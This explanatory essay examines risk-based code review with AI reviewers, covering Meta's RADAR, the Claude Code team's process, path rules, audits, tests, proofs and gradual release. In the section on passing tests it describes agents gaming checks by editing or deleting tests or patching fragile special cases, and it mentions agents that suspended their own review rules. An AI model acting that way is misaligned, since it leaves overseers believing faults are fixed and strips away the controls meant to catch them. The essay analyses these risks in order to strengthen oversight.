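Teams that can't read every change can have people read the ones most likely to do damage and let AI reviewers and tests check the rest. This can catch more harmful changes than hurrying through everything. But any such system also exempts some harmful changes from human review, and the results that Meta and Anthropic have published don't show how many of those a human reader would have caught.

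### How RADAR sorts changes at Meta

Meta's system is called RADAR, short for Risk Aware Diff Auto Review. Adams and colleagues write that a diff normally has to pass every stage to skip human review.

RADAR begins with who or what wrote the diff, because the later conditions depend on it.

| Source of the diff | What the source must show | Usual risk limit |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed script, such as one that reorganises imports | Meta has approved the script itself | None, and no AI review of each diff |
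| A script that uses a language model | Meta has vetted its configuration | Safest 20% |
| A coding agent following stored instructions | No incidents in 60 days, few reverts and rejections, and a daily cap | Safest 50% with a strong record, otherwise 20% |
| A person | A suitable role and a team on call for problems | Safest 5% |

The limit is much stricter for people than for agents because the agents' stored instructions cover narrow chores with a track record, while a person's diff could contain any kind of change.

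RADAR then requires human review of open-source code, code that needs additional approvals, and code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (a US law on financial reporting), regardless of who or what wrote it. For diffs written by people, RADAR also checks for forbidden phrases and certain file types.

The risk limits in the table refer to the Diff Risk Score. A machine learning model estimates how likely each diff is to cause a production incident (a failure in the live product) and ranks it against other diffs. Meta originally built the score to let low-risk changes through during code freezes, when merging normally stops. Each part of the company can set its own limit, and one has relaxed its limit so far that the score effectively no longer filters automated diffs.

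Next, an AI reviewer checks the code for safe kinds of change, such as deleting unused code or adding tests, and for warning signs, such as logic errors, security flaws and major restructuring. It accepts a diff only if it judges every part safe and rates its confidence at least 8 out of 10. Adams and colleagues don't report how often the reviewer is wrong at that confidence level, so an 8 can't be read as an 80% chance of being right.

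The diff also has to pass automatic checks. Approved diffs from automated sources then wait for a set time, during which a person can still reject them. If nobody looks at a diff, it lands, which reverses the usual default. Adams and colleagues don't say how long the wait is or how often anyone rejects a diff during it.

When a diff written by a person passes, it can land immediately, and a person reviews it afterwards. If it also meets stricter criteria, RADAR waives the later review too.

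### One change that passes and one that doesn't

Suppose the online shop used RADAR. An agent instructed to delete unused code removes a function for a gift-wrapping option that the shop dropped last year. The same instructions have produced hundreds of changes in the past 60 days without an incident, and today's total is below the cap. The risk score places the change among the safest 30%, within the 50% limit. The AI reviewer recognises it as a deletion of unused code, with a confidence of 9. The tests pass, nobody objects during the wait, and the change merges.

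Another agent has newer instructions to simplify complicated functions. It simplifies the function that calculates the order total, but makes the same mistake as in the earlier example, checking the total before subtracting vouchers. The change is short, the tests pass, and the risk score places it among the safest 15%, within the 20% limit for newer instructions. But the AI reviewer detects that two steps have been swapped, which can change the result, so the change goes to a person, who knows the voucher rule.

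If the AI reviewer had classified this change as harmless tidying, the mistake would have reached customers, because no other stage compares the code with the shop's rules. The shop could avoid depending on the AI reviewer here by having a person review every change to its pricing code.

### What the risk score would miss

Adams and colleagues write that Meta optimises the score for goals such as flagging 10% of diffs while catching 60% of those that cause incidents. This is a target, not a measured result. Suppose the score meets that target on 10,000 changes, 20 of which are harmful.

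| Group | Changes | Harmful changes | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 12 | 1 in 83 |
| Not flagged | 9,000 | 8 | 1 in 1,125 |

A random 1,000 changes would contain two harmful ones on average, so choosing by score is six times as good as choosing at random. But 40% of the harm is in the group scored as safer.

Suppose people find half of the harmful changes they read carefully. If they read only the 1,000 flagged changes, they catch six of the 20 harmful ones. If they read all 10,000 with the same care, they catch 10, but it takes about ten times as long. If they hurry through all 10,000 in the time it takes to read 1,000 carefully, they catch more than six only if they still find over 30% of the harmful changes, which seems unlikely at ten times the speed. So a team that is short of time should probably read by risk, but a team with enough time will catch more by reading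 everything.

RADAR is more cautious than this example because its usual limits exempt at most the safest 50% of diffs. If the score sorts the 9,000 unflagged changes at least as well as chance, the safest 5,000 should contain no more than four or five of the eight harmful ones, and the safest 2,000 no more than two. Lowering the limit exempts fewer harmful changes but leaves people with more to read.

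The exempted changes still go through the AI reviewer and the tests, which should stop some of the remaining harm. How much they stop depends on whether the AI reviewer also has trouble detecting the faults the score misses.

### Testing Meta's results

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 diffs and landed 331,720 of them, reaching 25,000 reviews in a day. The diffs it reviewed were reverted at a third of the rate of other diffs and caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. These differences are too large to be due to chance, but they don't show that automated review is safer than human review, because RADAR selects changes that are already unlikely to cause trouble.

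In the worked example, flagged changes are 13.5 times as likely to be harmful as the others before anyone reviews either group. RADAR adds further exclusions, and many of its diffs come from agents doing routine maintenance. Much of the fiftyfold gap could therefore come from selection. A fair test would randomly send some changes that qualify for RADAR to human reviewers instead. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta didn't assign diffs at random.

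Meta's method may also understate RADAR's revert and incident rates. It divided reverts and incidents by the number of diffs reviewed, but RADAR didn't land about 204,000 of those. Some probably landed later, after a person reviewed them. In the extreme case, if none did and the rate for other diffs counts only landed ones, RADAR's revert rate would be 54% of the rate for other diffs instead of 33%. Its incident rate would be about one thirty-first of theirs, which is still very low.

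A footnote contains more direct evidence. Domain experts examined all the incidents and seem to have concluded that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them, though the wording is unclear. Hindsight usually makes people overestimate how easily others could have foreseen an outcome, so it should have pushed the experts towards the opposite conclusion. But the paper doesn't give the number of incidents, and this evidence is much weaker if there were three than if there were 300.

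Meta also raised one risk limit from the safest 25% of diffs to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues say this increased the number of approvals without reducing safety. They report an approval rate of 60.31% after the change but none from before it. Their revert and incident rates cover all reviewed diffs, with no separate figures for the two periods, so we can't tell how the change affected safety.

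The reported fall of "over 330%" in the median time to close a diff is impossible, because a fall of 100% would bring it to zero. Perhaps human-reviewed diffs took 330% longer, or 4.3 times as long, which would make the real reduction 77%. The time diffs spent waiting for and undergoing review was 35% lower. Both comparisons have the same selection problem, because simple changes are also quicker to review. RADAR very likely saves reviewers a lot of time, but these figures don't establish how much.

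### How the Claude Code team reviews its code

Anthropic's Claude Code team also sorts changes by risk, and it puts more effort into limiting the damage after a merge. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, a post written with two colleagues, describes these layers:

1. Claude runs the tests and the build before opening a pull request, and a second agent reviews the change in a fresh context.
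2. CI runs on the pull request. AI agents search for bugs and vote on each finding, and a separate AI review looks for security problems. A failed check or an unresolved finding blocks the merge.
3. A classifier reads the change and decides whether zero, one or two people must approve it.
4. The checks run again with the change applied to the latest main version.
5. The team puts the merged change behind a flag, a switch that can turn it off quickly. Anthropic's own employees use it before the team gradually releases it to everyone else.

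People must always review some parts of the code. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a developer's commentary on the process, lists billing, the auto-updater and the CI files, and says an agent's approval never counts as a person's. These are sensible choices because a billing error costs customers money, a broken updater could stop its own fix from reaching them, and a mistake in the CI files could disable other checks.

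The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved and no increase in reverts or incidents. It tracks how many people approve each pull request, how much they comment, and how long changes wait for them. The one person involved can be the author, and if that person is the developer who directed the agent, nobody independent has read the change.

Between June and September, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team reverted fell by over 40%. The lower share is encouraging, but the total number of reverts may still have risen. If merges had doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, there would have been 20% more reverts. The team can also handle a fault by switching off a flag or merging a correction, which may not count as a revert. Claude may also have written better code by September, so the figures don't show that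 reducing human review was harmless.

Every reviewer in the process is Claude, which paddo considers the main weakness of the process. In paddo's logs, models from other companies did 51 reviews of code that Claude had already reviewed, and 29 found a serious bug. This is weak evidence, because one large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 and some of the bugs arrived in commits made between the two reviews. Still, if Claude also judges how risky a change is, the misunderstanding that caused a bug could lead it to rate the change as harmless enough to skip human review.

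One of the team's pull requests went through more than 50 rounds of AI review overnight, so the AI reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. The team also says it is still missing a control, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026).

According to paddo, the team tests the AI reviewer by turning each past incident into a test case and rejecting any change that doesn't improve the reviewer's score. This is a good method because it should prevent repeats of known failures, though it can't test for kinds of failure that haven't happened yet.

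### Rules based on file paths

A team can also decide who must review a change based on which files it touches. In November 2026 Anthropic began offering this in Claude Ship, a set of three agents for work on pull requests. Anthropic's AI reviewer previously left approval to people, but one of the new agents can approve changes where a team's rules allow it. Kobie (2026), in *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*, reports Anthropic's warning that the service may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities.

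The rules are in a file stored with the code. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* suggests requiring two people for billing code, and one person for test fixtures (the sample data that tests use) once the AI review has passed. When several rules cover a change, the strictest one applies. If the online shop required two people for billing and nobody for its help pages, a pull request that changed both would need two people.

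Path rules are easy to understand and don't depend on a model's assessment of the change. They can also send code to people with the right knowledge. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* says people should review where domain expertise matters. The voucher rule shows how this differs from reviewing by risk, because the change looked minor to anyone who didn't know the rule.

Path rules can miss risky changes because a file's location doesn't show everything that depends on it. Suppose the shop's billing code uses a general rounding function stored in a different folder. Someone could change every customer's bill by editing that function without touching a billing file. The shop could add the function's file to the protected list, but only if it knew about the connection. Claude Approvals can combine paths with other conditions, such as the number of changed lines or a model's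 judgement of the risk.

The settings also allow a change to be merged unread in several ways. The author can count as one of the required people, so a rule that requires one person may not bring in a second reader. A rule that lets Claude approve changes doesn't start an AI review, so Claude can approve a change that has had no review. The rules block a merge only if the team also sets GitHub to require the check. A team can first run the rules in a trial mode that shows their results without enforcing them.

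The rules need protection too, as Bashi AI learned when its agents suspended theirs. In *We don't require human review on most PRs anymore*, a team reports that it classes the script that defines "high-risk" as high-risk, so only a person can approve a change to it. Anthropic's command for opening and following up pull requests also does not commit changes to files that set rules, according to Osmani (2026) in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*.

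### Where risk scores can go wrong

A risk model is trained on past changes and the incidents that followed, but people had reviewed most of those changes before they were merged. Suppose a company's reviewers were good at spotting mistakes in code that handles dates. Few changes to that code would have caused incidents, so the model would rate such changes as low risk. If the company then exempted them from review, it would remove the check that had been preventing incidents.

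Agents also change the kind of code that gets submitted. A model might have learned that small changes by experienced developers rarely cause trouble, but an agent using such a developer's account may have much less context about the system. The model needs regular retraining on recent changes, including some that people didn't review.

A limit such as "the safest 50%" has another drawback. If all the code becomes riskier and Meta ranks diffs only against other recent ones, half of them still qualify. In the worked example, if the number of harmful changes doubled to 40 and the score sorted them equally well, the unflagged group would contain 16 instead of 8. With a limit on the estimated chance of an incident, fewer diffs would qualify as the risk rose, as long as the estimates stayed accurate.

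Some harm appears too late to affect the score. A mistake in the shop's annual tax report might go unnoticed until January, long after the agent that made it has passed RADAR's 60-day check. Meta's published results may also miss late harm, because many of the 535,000 diffs may have been recent when Meta counted the incidents. At the peak rate of 25,000 a day, RADAR would review that many in about three weeks. Adams and colleagues also note that developers may fix a fault without declaring an incident, and that their figures don't measure whether code becomes harder to maintain.

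Changes can also be safe alone but harmful together. Suppose two of the shop's functions check that a refund isn't larger than the original payment. One agent removes the first check because the second makes it unnecessary, and another agent removes the second because of the first. Each change is correct when its reviewer reads it, but after both merge, nothing stops a refund from exceeding the original payment. Reviewing each change separately would miss this, but the Claude Code team's practice of repeating the checks on the latest version of the code would catch it if a test covered oversized refunds.

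The opposite problem is one mistake repeated many times. If an agent's instructions contain a wrong assumption, hundreds of changes may share it, and each may look equally safe. RADAR's daily caps limit how far such a mistake can spread before someone notices, although a cap of 2,000 still allows a lot of damage.

### Checking a random sample of exempted changes

Teams can find out what they are missing by having people review a random sample of the changes that qualified to skip review. A random sample represents all the exempted changes, including those nobody would think to check.

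Suppose a share *p* of the exempted changes are faulty. The chance that a random sample of *n* of them contains no faulty ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of roughly 3/*n*. If a team checks a random sample of 300 exempted changes and finds no faults, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all its exempted changes are faulty.

That assumes the reviewers notice every fault. If they find only half, the limit doubles. The reading times below are for 60-line changes read carefully at 200 lines an hour.

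| Changes checked, with no fault found | Limit if reviewers find every fault | Limit if they find half | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6% | 30 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 2% | 90 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 900 hours |

Audits are therefore a poor way to measure rare disasters. In the worked example, eight of the 9,000 unflagged changes are harmful, or about 0.09%. A random sample of 300 would include at least one of them only about 24% of the time, so finding none would be weak evidence that the unflagged changes are safe.

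The required sample size depends on how rare the faults are and hardly at all on how many changes the team exempts, which favours large companies. A sample of 3,000 changes would be about an eighth of the diffs that RADAR reviewed on its busiest day, but checking that many would take all the available reviewing time of the ten-person team in the earlier example for nine weeks.

Smaller audits are much better at measuring common faults than rare ones. If reviewers find defects in 15 of 300 changes, the rate of detectable defects among all exempted changes is probably between 3% and 8%. The details of those defects may be more useful than the rate. For example, if 12 of the 15 came from the same set of agent instructions, the team should stop exempting changes from that source.

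The team in *We don't require human review on most PRs anymore* labels every change that an AI approved and uses the labels in a weekly retrospective. The team could turn this into an audit by having someone read a random sample of those changes in full.

Picking the sample before merging would be better still. The team could send a random 2% of the changes that qualify to skip review through the normal queue, without telling reviewers which ones they are. Reviewers would then treat them like any other change and could stop the faulty ones. The team could also compare the outcomes of these changes with those of the other 98%, a fair test that Meta's results lack. Detecting a difference in incidents would take a very large number of changes, but the team would learn much sooner how often reviewers find something worth fixing.

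## Tests, specifications and proofs in place of reading

When nobody reads a change, its safety depends largely on automatic checks. Tests and mathematical proofs can establish things that a reviewer can't confirm by reading, such as that a program won't crash on any input up to a certain size. But a person still has to decide what the code should do and make sure the checks cover exactly that. Automatic checks also don't teach anyone how the system works, which matters when something breaks.

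### Three ways to check one function

The online shop delivers free if the customer pays at least €50 after vouchers, and otherwise charges €4.99. With all amounts in cents, the rule fits in one function:

```python
def delivery_charge(basket, voucher):
    return 0 if basket - voucher >= 5000 else 499
```

The voucher mistake described earlier produces this version instead:

```python
def delivery_charge(basket, voucher):
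    return 0 if basket >= 5000 else 499
```

An ordinary test runs the function on one chosen case and compares the result with the expected answer. Suppose the shop tests baskets of €49.99, €50 and €60, all without a voucher. Both versions pass. A test with a €60 basket and a €20 voucher would expose the mistake, but only someone who thought of vouchers would write it. Anyone who relies on tests instead of reading the code has to notice which cases are missing, and that can be harder than reading the code.

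In a property-based test, a developer states a rule and a tool checks it on many generated inputs. The rule might be that anyone who pays less than €50 after vouchers must pay for delivery. If the tool picks baskets of up to €100 and vouchers of up to €20 at random, the faulty version breaks the rule on about one input in ten, so 100 inputs will almost certainly reveal the mistake.

Random tests can miss rarer faults. If the developer had written "more than 5000" instead of "5000 or more", the function would be wrong only for customers who pay exactly €50, or about one random input in 10,000. Even with a rule that covers this case, 1,000 random inputs would have only about a 10% chance of including it. A tool that can identify the limit can improve those odds by trying values close to it.

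A proof covers every input at once. It starts from a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. For all whole numbers *b* (the basket) and *v* (the voucher) from zero upwards, the shop's specification is

charge(b, v) = 0 if b − v ≥ 5000, and 499 otherwise

A program called a proof assistant then checks every logical step from the code to this statement. The first version of the function satisfies the specification, but the proof assistant would reject any attempt to prove the faulty one correct because it doesn't.

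### A valid proof of the wrong rule

Now suppose that the specification is slightly different:

if b − v ≥ 5000, then charge(b, v) = 0

In words, customers who pay €50 or more get free delivery. This specification doesn't cover customers who pay less, though it sounds like the shop's rule. The faulty version satisfies it, because anyone who pays at least €50 after a voucher must have had a basket of at least €50. An agent could prove this for every possible order, and the shop would still give free delivery to the customer who pays €40. A function that never charged anyone for delivery would also satisfy the specification.

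Real specifications can have similar gaps. *log who watches the watchers*, a blog post about the compression library lean-zip, quotes one of the library's main theorems, that compressing any data under one gigabyte and then decompressing the result gives back the original. This is a strong guarantee against losing data, but on its own it doesn't rule out a library that returns all data unchanged, without making it smaller.

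Even a complete specification covers only the function it describes. If the checkout code passed the basket and voucher to that function in the wrong order, nearly every customer would pay for delivery, even though the proof would still be valid. A proof also cannot determine whether a gift card counts as a voucher.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What a person still has to read |
|---|---|---|
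| Ordinary tests | The answers are as expected in the chosen cases | The cases and expected answers, with an eye for what is missing |
| Property-based tests | No generated input broke the stated rule | The rule and the range of inputs |
| Proof | The rule holds for every input within the assumptions | The rule, the assumptions, and how the proved code connects to the rest |

For the delivery function, the specification is about as long as the code, so a reviewer might as well read the code. Specifications save the most reading when they are much shorter than the code, as with compression. Much business software is closer to the delivery function, with many small rules and exceptions that somebody has to write down correctly.

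### Whether agents supply matching checks

Agents could reduce the need for reading if their pull requests came with suitable checks. In *VeeReview*, Dautovi and Wu (2026) tested whether they do by comparing 1,454 pull requests by agents with the same number by people, paired by project, date and, as far as possible, size. They looked for four kinds of match between a change and its check, such as a unit test for changed logic or an integration test for a changed interface. A fixed rule decided whether changed logic had a unit test, and a language model judged the other three kinds.

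Dautovi and Wu predicted that agents would more often leave changes without a matching check. They found that agents did so less often for all four kinds, by 3.3 to 13.3 percentage points, although the difference for interfaces could be due to chance.

However, the measuring tool was unreliable. Two people labelled 25 of the pull requests, and Dautovi and Wu had required the tool to agree with at least 80% of the labels for each kind of match. It agreed with between 4% and 60%. When Dautovi and Wu ran the tool again on identical pull requests, a quarter of its results changed. The two people agreed with each other only a little more often than chance would predict, so their labels are a poor standard too. If people can't agree on whether a change has the checks it needs, a team will struggle to automate that decision.

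In a sample from the AIDev collection, agents included tests in 32.5% of their pull requests and people in 23.7%. The agents' changes were also somewhat longer, which may explain part of the difference, and the collection predates today's agents. A test also adds little if it repeats the author's misunderstanding, and Konstantinou and colleagues found this weakness in tests written after faulty code.

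### Passing the tests without fixing the fault

Suppose the shop adds the missing voucher test, which fails, and asks an agent to make it pass. The agent could correct the function, but it could also change the expected charge from €4.99 to zero, delete the test, or add a special case for a €60 basket with a €20 voucher. CI would pass in every case. Changing or deleting the test may not be cheating, because tests do go out of date and the agent may have concluded that this one had.

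Something similar happens with security fixes. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 try to repair six serious and complex vulnerabilities under varied instructions. The models rarely succeeded. They often fixed only some of the vulnerable code, or added fragile checks that satisfied the tests but left the underlying cause in place. The cases were chosen to be hard, and the standard was high, since a patch had to block every known attack without wrongly changing anything else. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released stronger models since. The failed patches that passed the tests were probably the most dangerous, because a team would believe it had fixed the problem.

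A team can make this harder by having a person approve every change to an existing test, and by keeping some tests where the agent can't see or edit them. The first measure takes little time, because a changed expected answer is often a single line. A reviewer who sees the charge in the voucher test change from €4.99 to zero only needs to know the shop's rule to object.

### Testing gets more expensive too

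Automatic checks also have limited capacity. According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding is straining CI*, the number of CI jobs at the company rose 25-fold in six months. Testing can grow faster than code. If a team merges twice as many changes and runs twice as many tests on each, it runs four times as many tests.

The usual remedy is test impact analysis, which selects only the tests that a change could affect. Anthropic had to patch its selection service three times before finding a lasting solution. Selection also creates a new way to miss faults. If the service has no record that the shop's billing code uses a general rounding function, it may skip the billing tests when someone edits that function.

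A team can also run slow tests after the merge. Changes then merge sooner, but a faulty one may reach customers before a test fails, so the team has to hold back each change's release until the remaining tests pass. If a test fails and 50 changes have merged since the last run, somebody has to work out which one caused the failure.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

Proofs used to take far too much work for most software. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the effort behind seL4, the small core of an operating system, at about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. CompCert, a verified compiler, took about three person-years.

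In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that AI would make proofs much easier to produce, and that he would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. Language models are well suited to writing proofs because a proof checker rejects invalid ones and the model can try again. People have to read the statement being proved, but not the proof itself.

A project by Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specialises in such proofs, supports the prediction about cost. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs total 180 million lines, according to the headline of Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million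 Lines of Proofs* (2026), and a person reading 200 lines an hour would need 900,000 hours to read them.

The project began with fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Anthropic and Theorem turned each test into a specification that no input under 64 megabytes can cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude proved this for 239 fuzz tests, about two per library.

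While working on the proofs, Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. One of them, in the widely used library libexpat, let certain inputs write past the end of a block of memory. Some of the bugs had gone undetected for years.

The guarantee has several limits:

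- It covers only the parts of each library that the fuzz tests reach.
- It assumes a program that does one thing at a time, with a fixed amount of memory, on a simplified model of Linux.
- It applies to versions compiled for RISC-V processors, while most computers and phones use other kinds.
- Claude couldn't prove some of the specifications, and some libraries passed only after it had patched them.

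A program can be wrong without crashing, which is the biggest limit for code review. Neither version of the delivery function crashes, so both would pass a proof of this kind. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) makes the same point about automated bug-finding tools, which rarely detect violations of a program's unwritten rules. The seL4 proof is much stronger in this respect because it shows that the code does exactly what a detailed specification requires. The two projects' costs are therefore not directly comparable.

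Anthropic and Theorem went further in two cases. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression method zlib follows its published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it follows a formal description of Python's behaviour. The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million generated programs on both this interpreter and the standard one. The results matched for 99.95% of the programs, and the differences all came from known unusual cases. The proof assumes that the formal description is accurate, which only a test against the real Python could check.

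### Who checks the specification

If an agent writes the code, the specification and the proof, all three can contain the same misunderstanding. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the specification is now the hard part of the work because proofs have become easy to produce. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells expertise in this area, but their examples are persuasive.

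In one example, researchers gave a model the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct answer is 45). The model translated the claim into formal language but added the assumption that *x* is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. A delivery rule that applied only to baskets worth less than zero would be just as easy to prove, but the proof would be useless because no such basket exists.

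Tolmach and Klaus also cite an agent that wrote formal statements of graduate-level mathematics. 89.5% of the statements compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In another study, language models that judged AI-written specifications missed a quarter of the faulty ones. An AI reviewer can therefore help with specifications, but it can't replace someone who knows what the program is for.

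A proof about a simplified description of a program may also not hold for the program itself. Researchers asked Claude to describe how etcd, a database, keeps its copies consistent. Claude produced something close to the textbook version of the method, which passed every check but bore little resemblance to etcd's code. The 123-library project largely avoided this problem by working directly on the compiled programs.

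AI-written proofs can still be useful. Tolmach and Klaus describe how the head of Claude Code had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise one of Anthropic's software kits, which led to 16 pull requests fixing bugs. Writing down precisely what code should do exposes mistakes even if nobody finishes a proof. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is also optimistic about the technique but warns that people mean many different things by "formally verified". A reviewer who sees that label should first ask which statement was proved.

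### What gradual release can contain

Some faults will get past every check, so many teams, including the Claude Code team, also release merged changes to a small group first to limit the damage.

Suppose the shop handles 10,000 orders a day, and the voucher mistake gives 5% of them free delivery. Using the new code for every order would cost the shop about €2,500 a day, compared with about €25 if only 1% of orders went through it.

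But the smaller release also makes the fault harder to notice. If 40% of orders normally qualify for free delivery, the trial group of 100 orders a day will have about 40, give or take five. The mistake raises that to 45, which is still within the normal daily range. The difference would take between four and nine days to stand out, and only if someone was tracking free deliveries, because customers won't complain about a mistake in their favour. A team that released the change to everyone after one day without visible problems would miss the fault.

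| Fault | How soon the team would notice | What remains after a revert |
|---|---|---|
| The checkout crashes | Within minutes | Some lost orders |
| Delivery is wrongly free | After days, or at the end of the month | Lost income |
| Customers pay twice for one order | When customers complain | Refunds and apologies |
| Customers can see each other's addresses | Possibly never | The leaked addresses |
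| A change deletes old orders | When someone needs one | Missing records, unless there is a backup |

Gradual release works best for faults that are obvious and reversible. It is a poor defence against data leaks, because even a 1% release exposes real people's information, which nobody can recall afterwards. Reverting can cause new problems if the faulty version has already saved data in a format that the old version can't read. Changes that handle personal data or alter stored records therefore need more checking before the merge, even if the team can revert them quickly.

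Monitoring also takes people's time. On the Claude Code team, the author of a change and the engineers on call watch it after release. A developer whose agents merge ten changes a day can't watch each one closely, so attention can run short again after the merge. Wang recognises this risk and counts time spent repairing bad code as part of the time review takes. Otherwise a team could seem to save hours that it only spends later.

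### Whether anyone needs to understand the whole system

Code review also spreads knowledge of the code, and tests and proofs don't replace that. According to InfoQ, the Claude Code team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of how all the parts of its codebase fit together. The team doesn't think anyone needs one. Instead, according to *Claude Code Is Getting Harder to Hold in Your Head* (claudenews, 2026), people ask Claude to explain whichever part they need at the time.

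The claim is less radical than it sounds, because large systems became too big for any one person to understand long before AI. The reviewer at the online shop knew the checkout code and may have known nothing about the warehouse software. Teams managed because somebody understood each part. That somebody will still understand each part is much less certain when Claude writes about 90% of the code and the team aims to involve at most one person in most changes.

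*Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that other checks can fully replace reading. Team members used to learn how a system fitted together as a side effect of reading each other's changes. If they stop reading, they lose that knowledge unless the team finds another way to provide it. Osmani is enthusiastic about coding agents and later co-wrote the Claude Code team's account of its review process. That account describes code review as having two jobs, building shared understanding and finding faults, but deals mainly with finding faults.

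Claudenews, a pseudonymous commentator, objects that usually getting by without a full mental model is different from never needing one. Claudenews also asks how a team would notice a confident but wrong explanation if Claude both writes the code and explains it.

The shop's voucher mistake shows how that could happen. Suppose the accounts department reports that income from delivery has fallen. A developer who knows the voucher rule will soon suspect the checkout. One who doesn't might ask an agent, which would find that the function matches the incomplete specification and report that the code works as intended. That explanation would describe the code correctly but wouldn't help the developer find the fault.

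But an agent that can search sales records and recent changes might trace the loss faster than any developer, and many faults leave that kind of evidence. People's knowledge matters most when the missing fact isn't written down or is written down incorrectly.

The evidence on how much understanding matters is mostly indirect. The Microsoft studies described earlier suggest that people review better when they know the code, and that many developers now learn less from reviewing. These studies did not measure whether people can still repair a system that AI wrote.

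The Claude Code team's falling revert rate is evidence to the contrary, but it doesn't show how long repairs take, or whether anyone could make them without Claude. It also covers only June to September, a short time for knowledge to fade, especially while people who remember the older code are still on the team. The failed security patches are a reason not to leave repairs entirely to AI. Mierczuk and colleagues concluded that such work still needs oversight by skilled engineers who know the codebase.

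A team could test how well it understands its code by planting a fault in a test copy of a part that nobody has read for months. It would time how long a developer takes to find the fault without AI, then repeat the test with a different fault and with AI. If nobody can find the fault without AI, the team depends on its agents to repair that part, and it should learn this before a real failure that the agents explain incorrectly.
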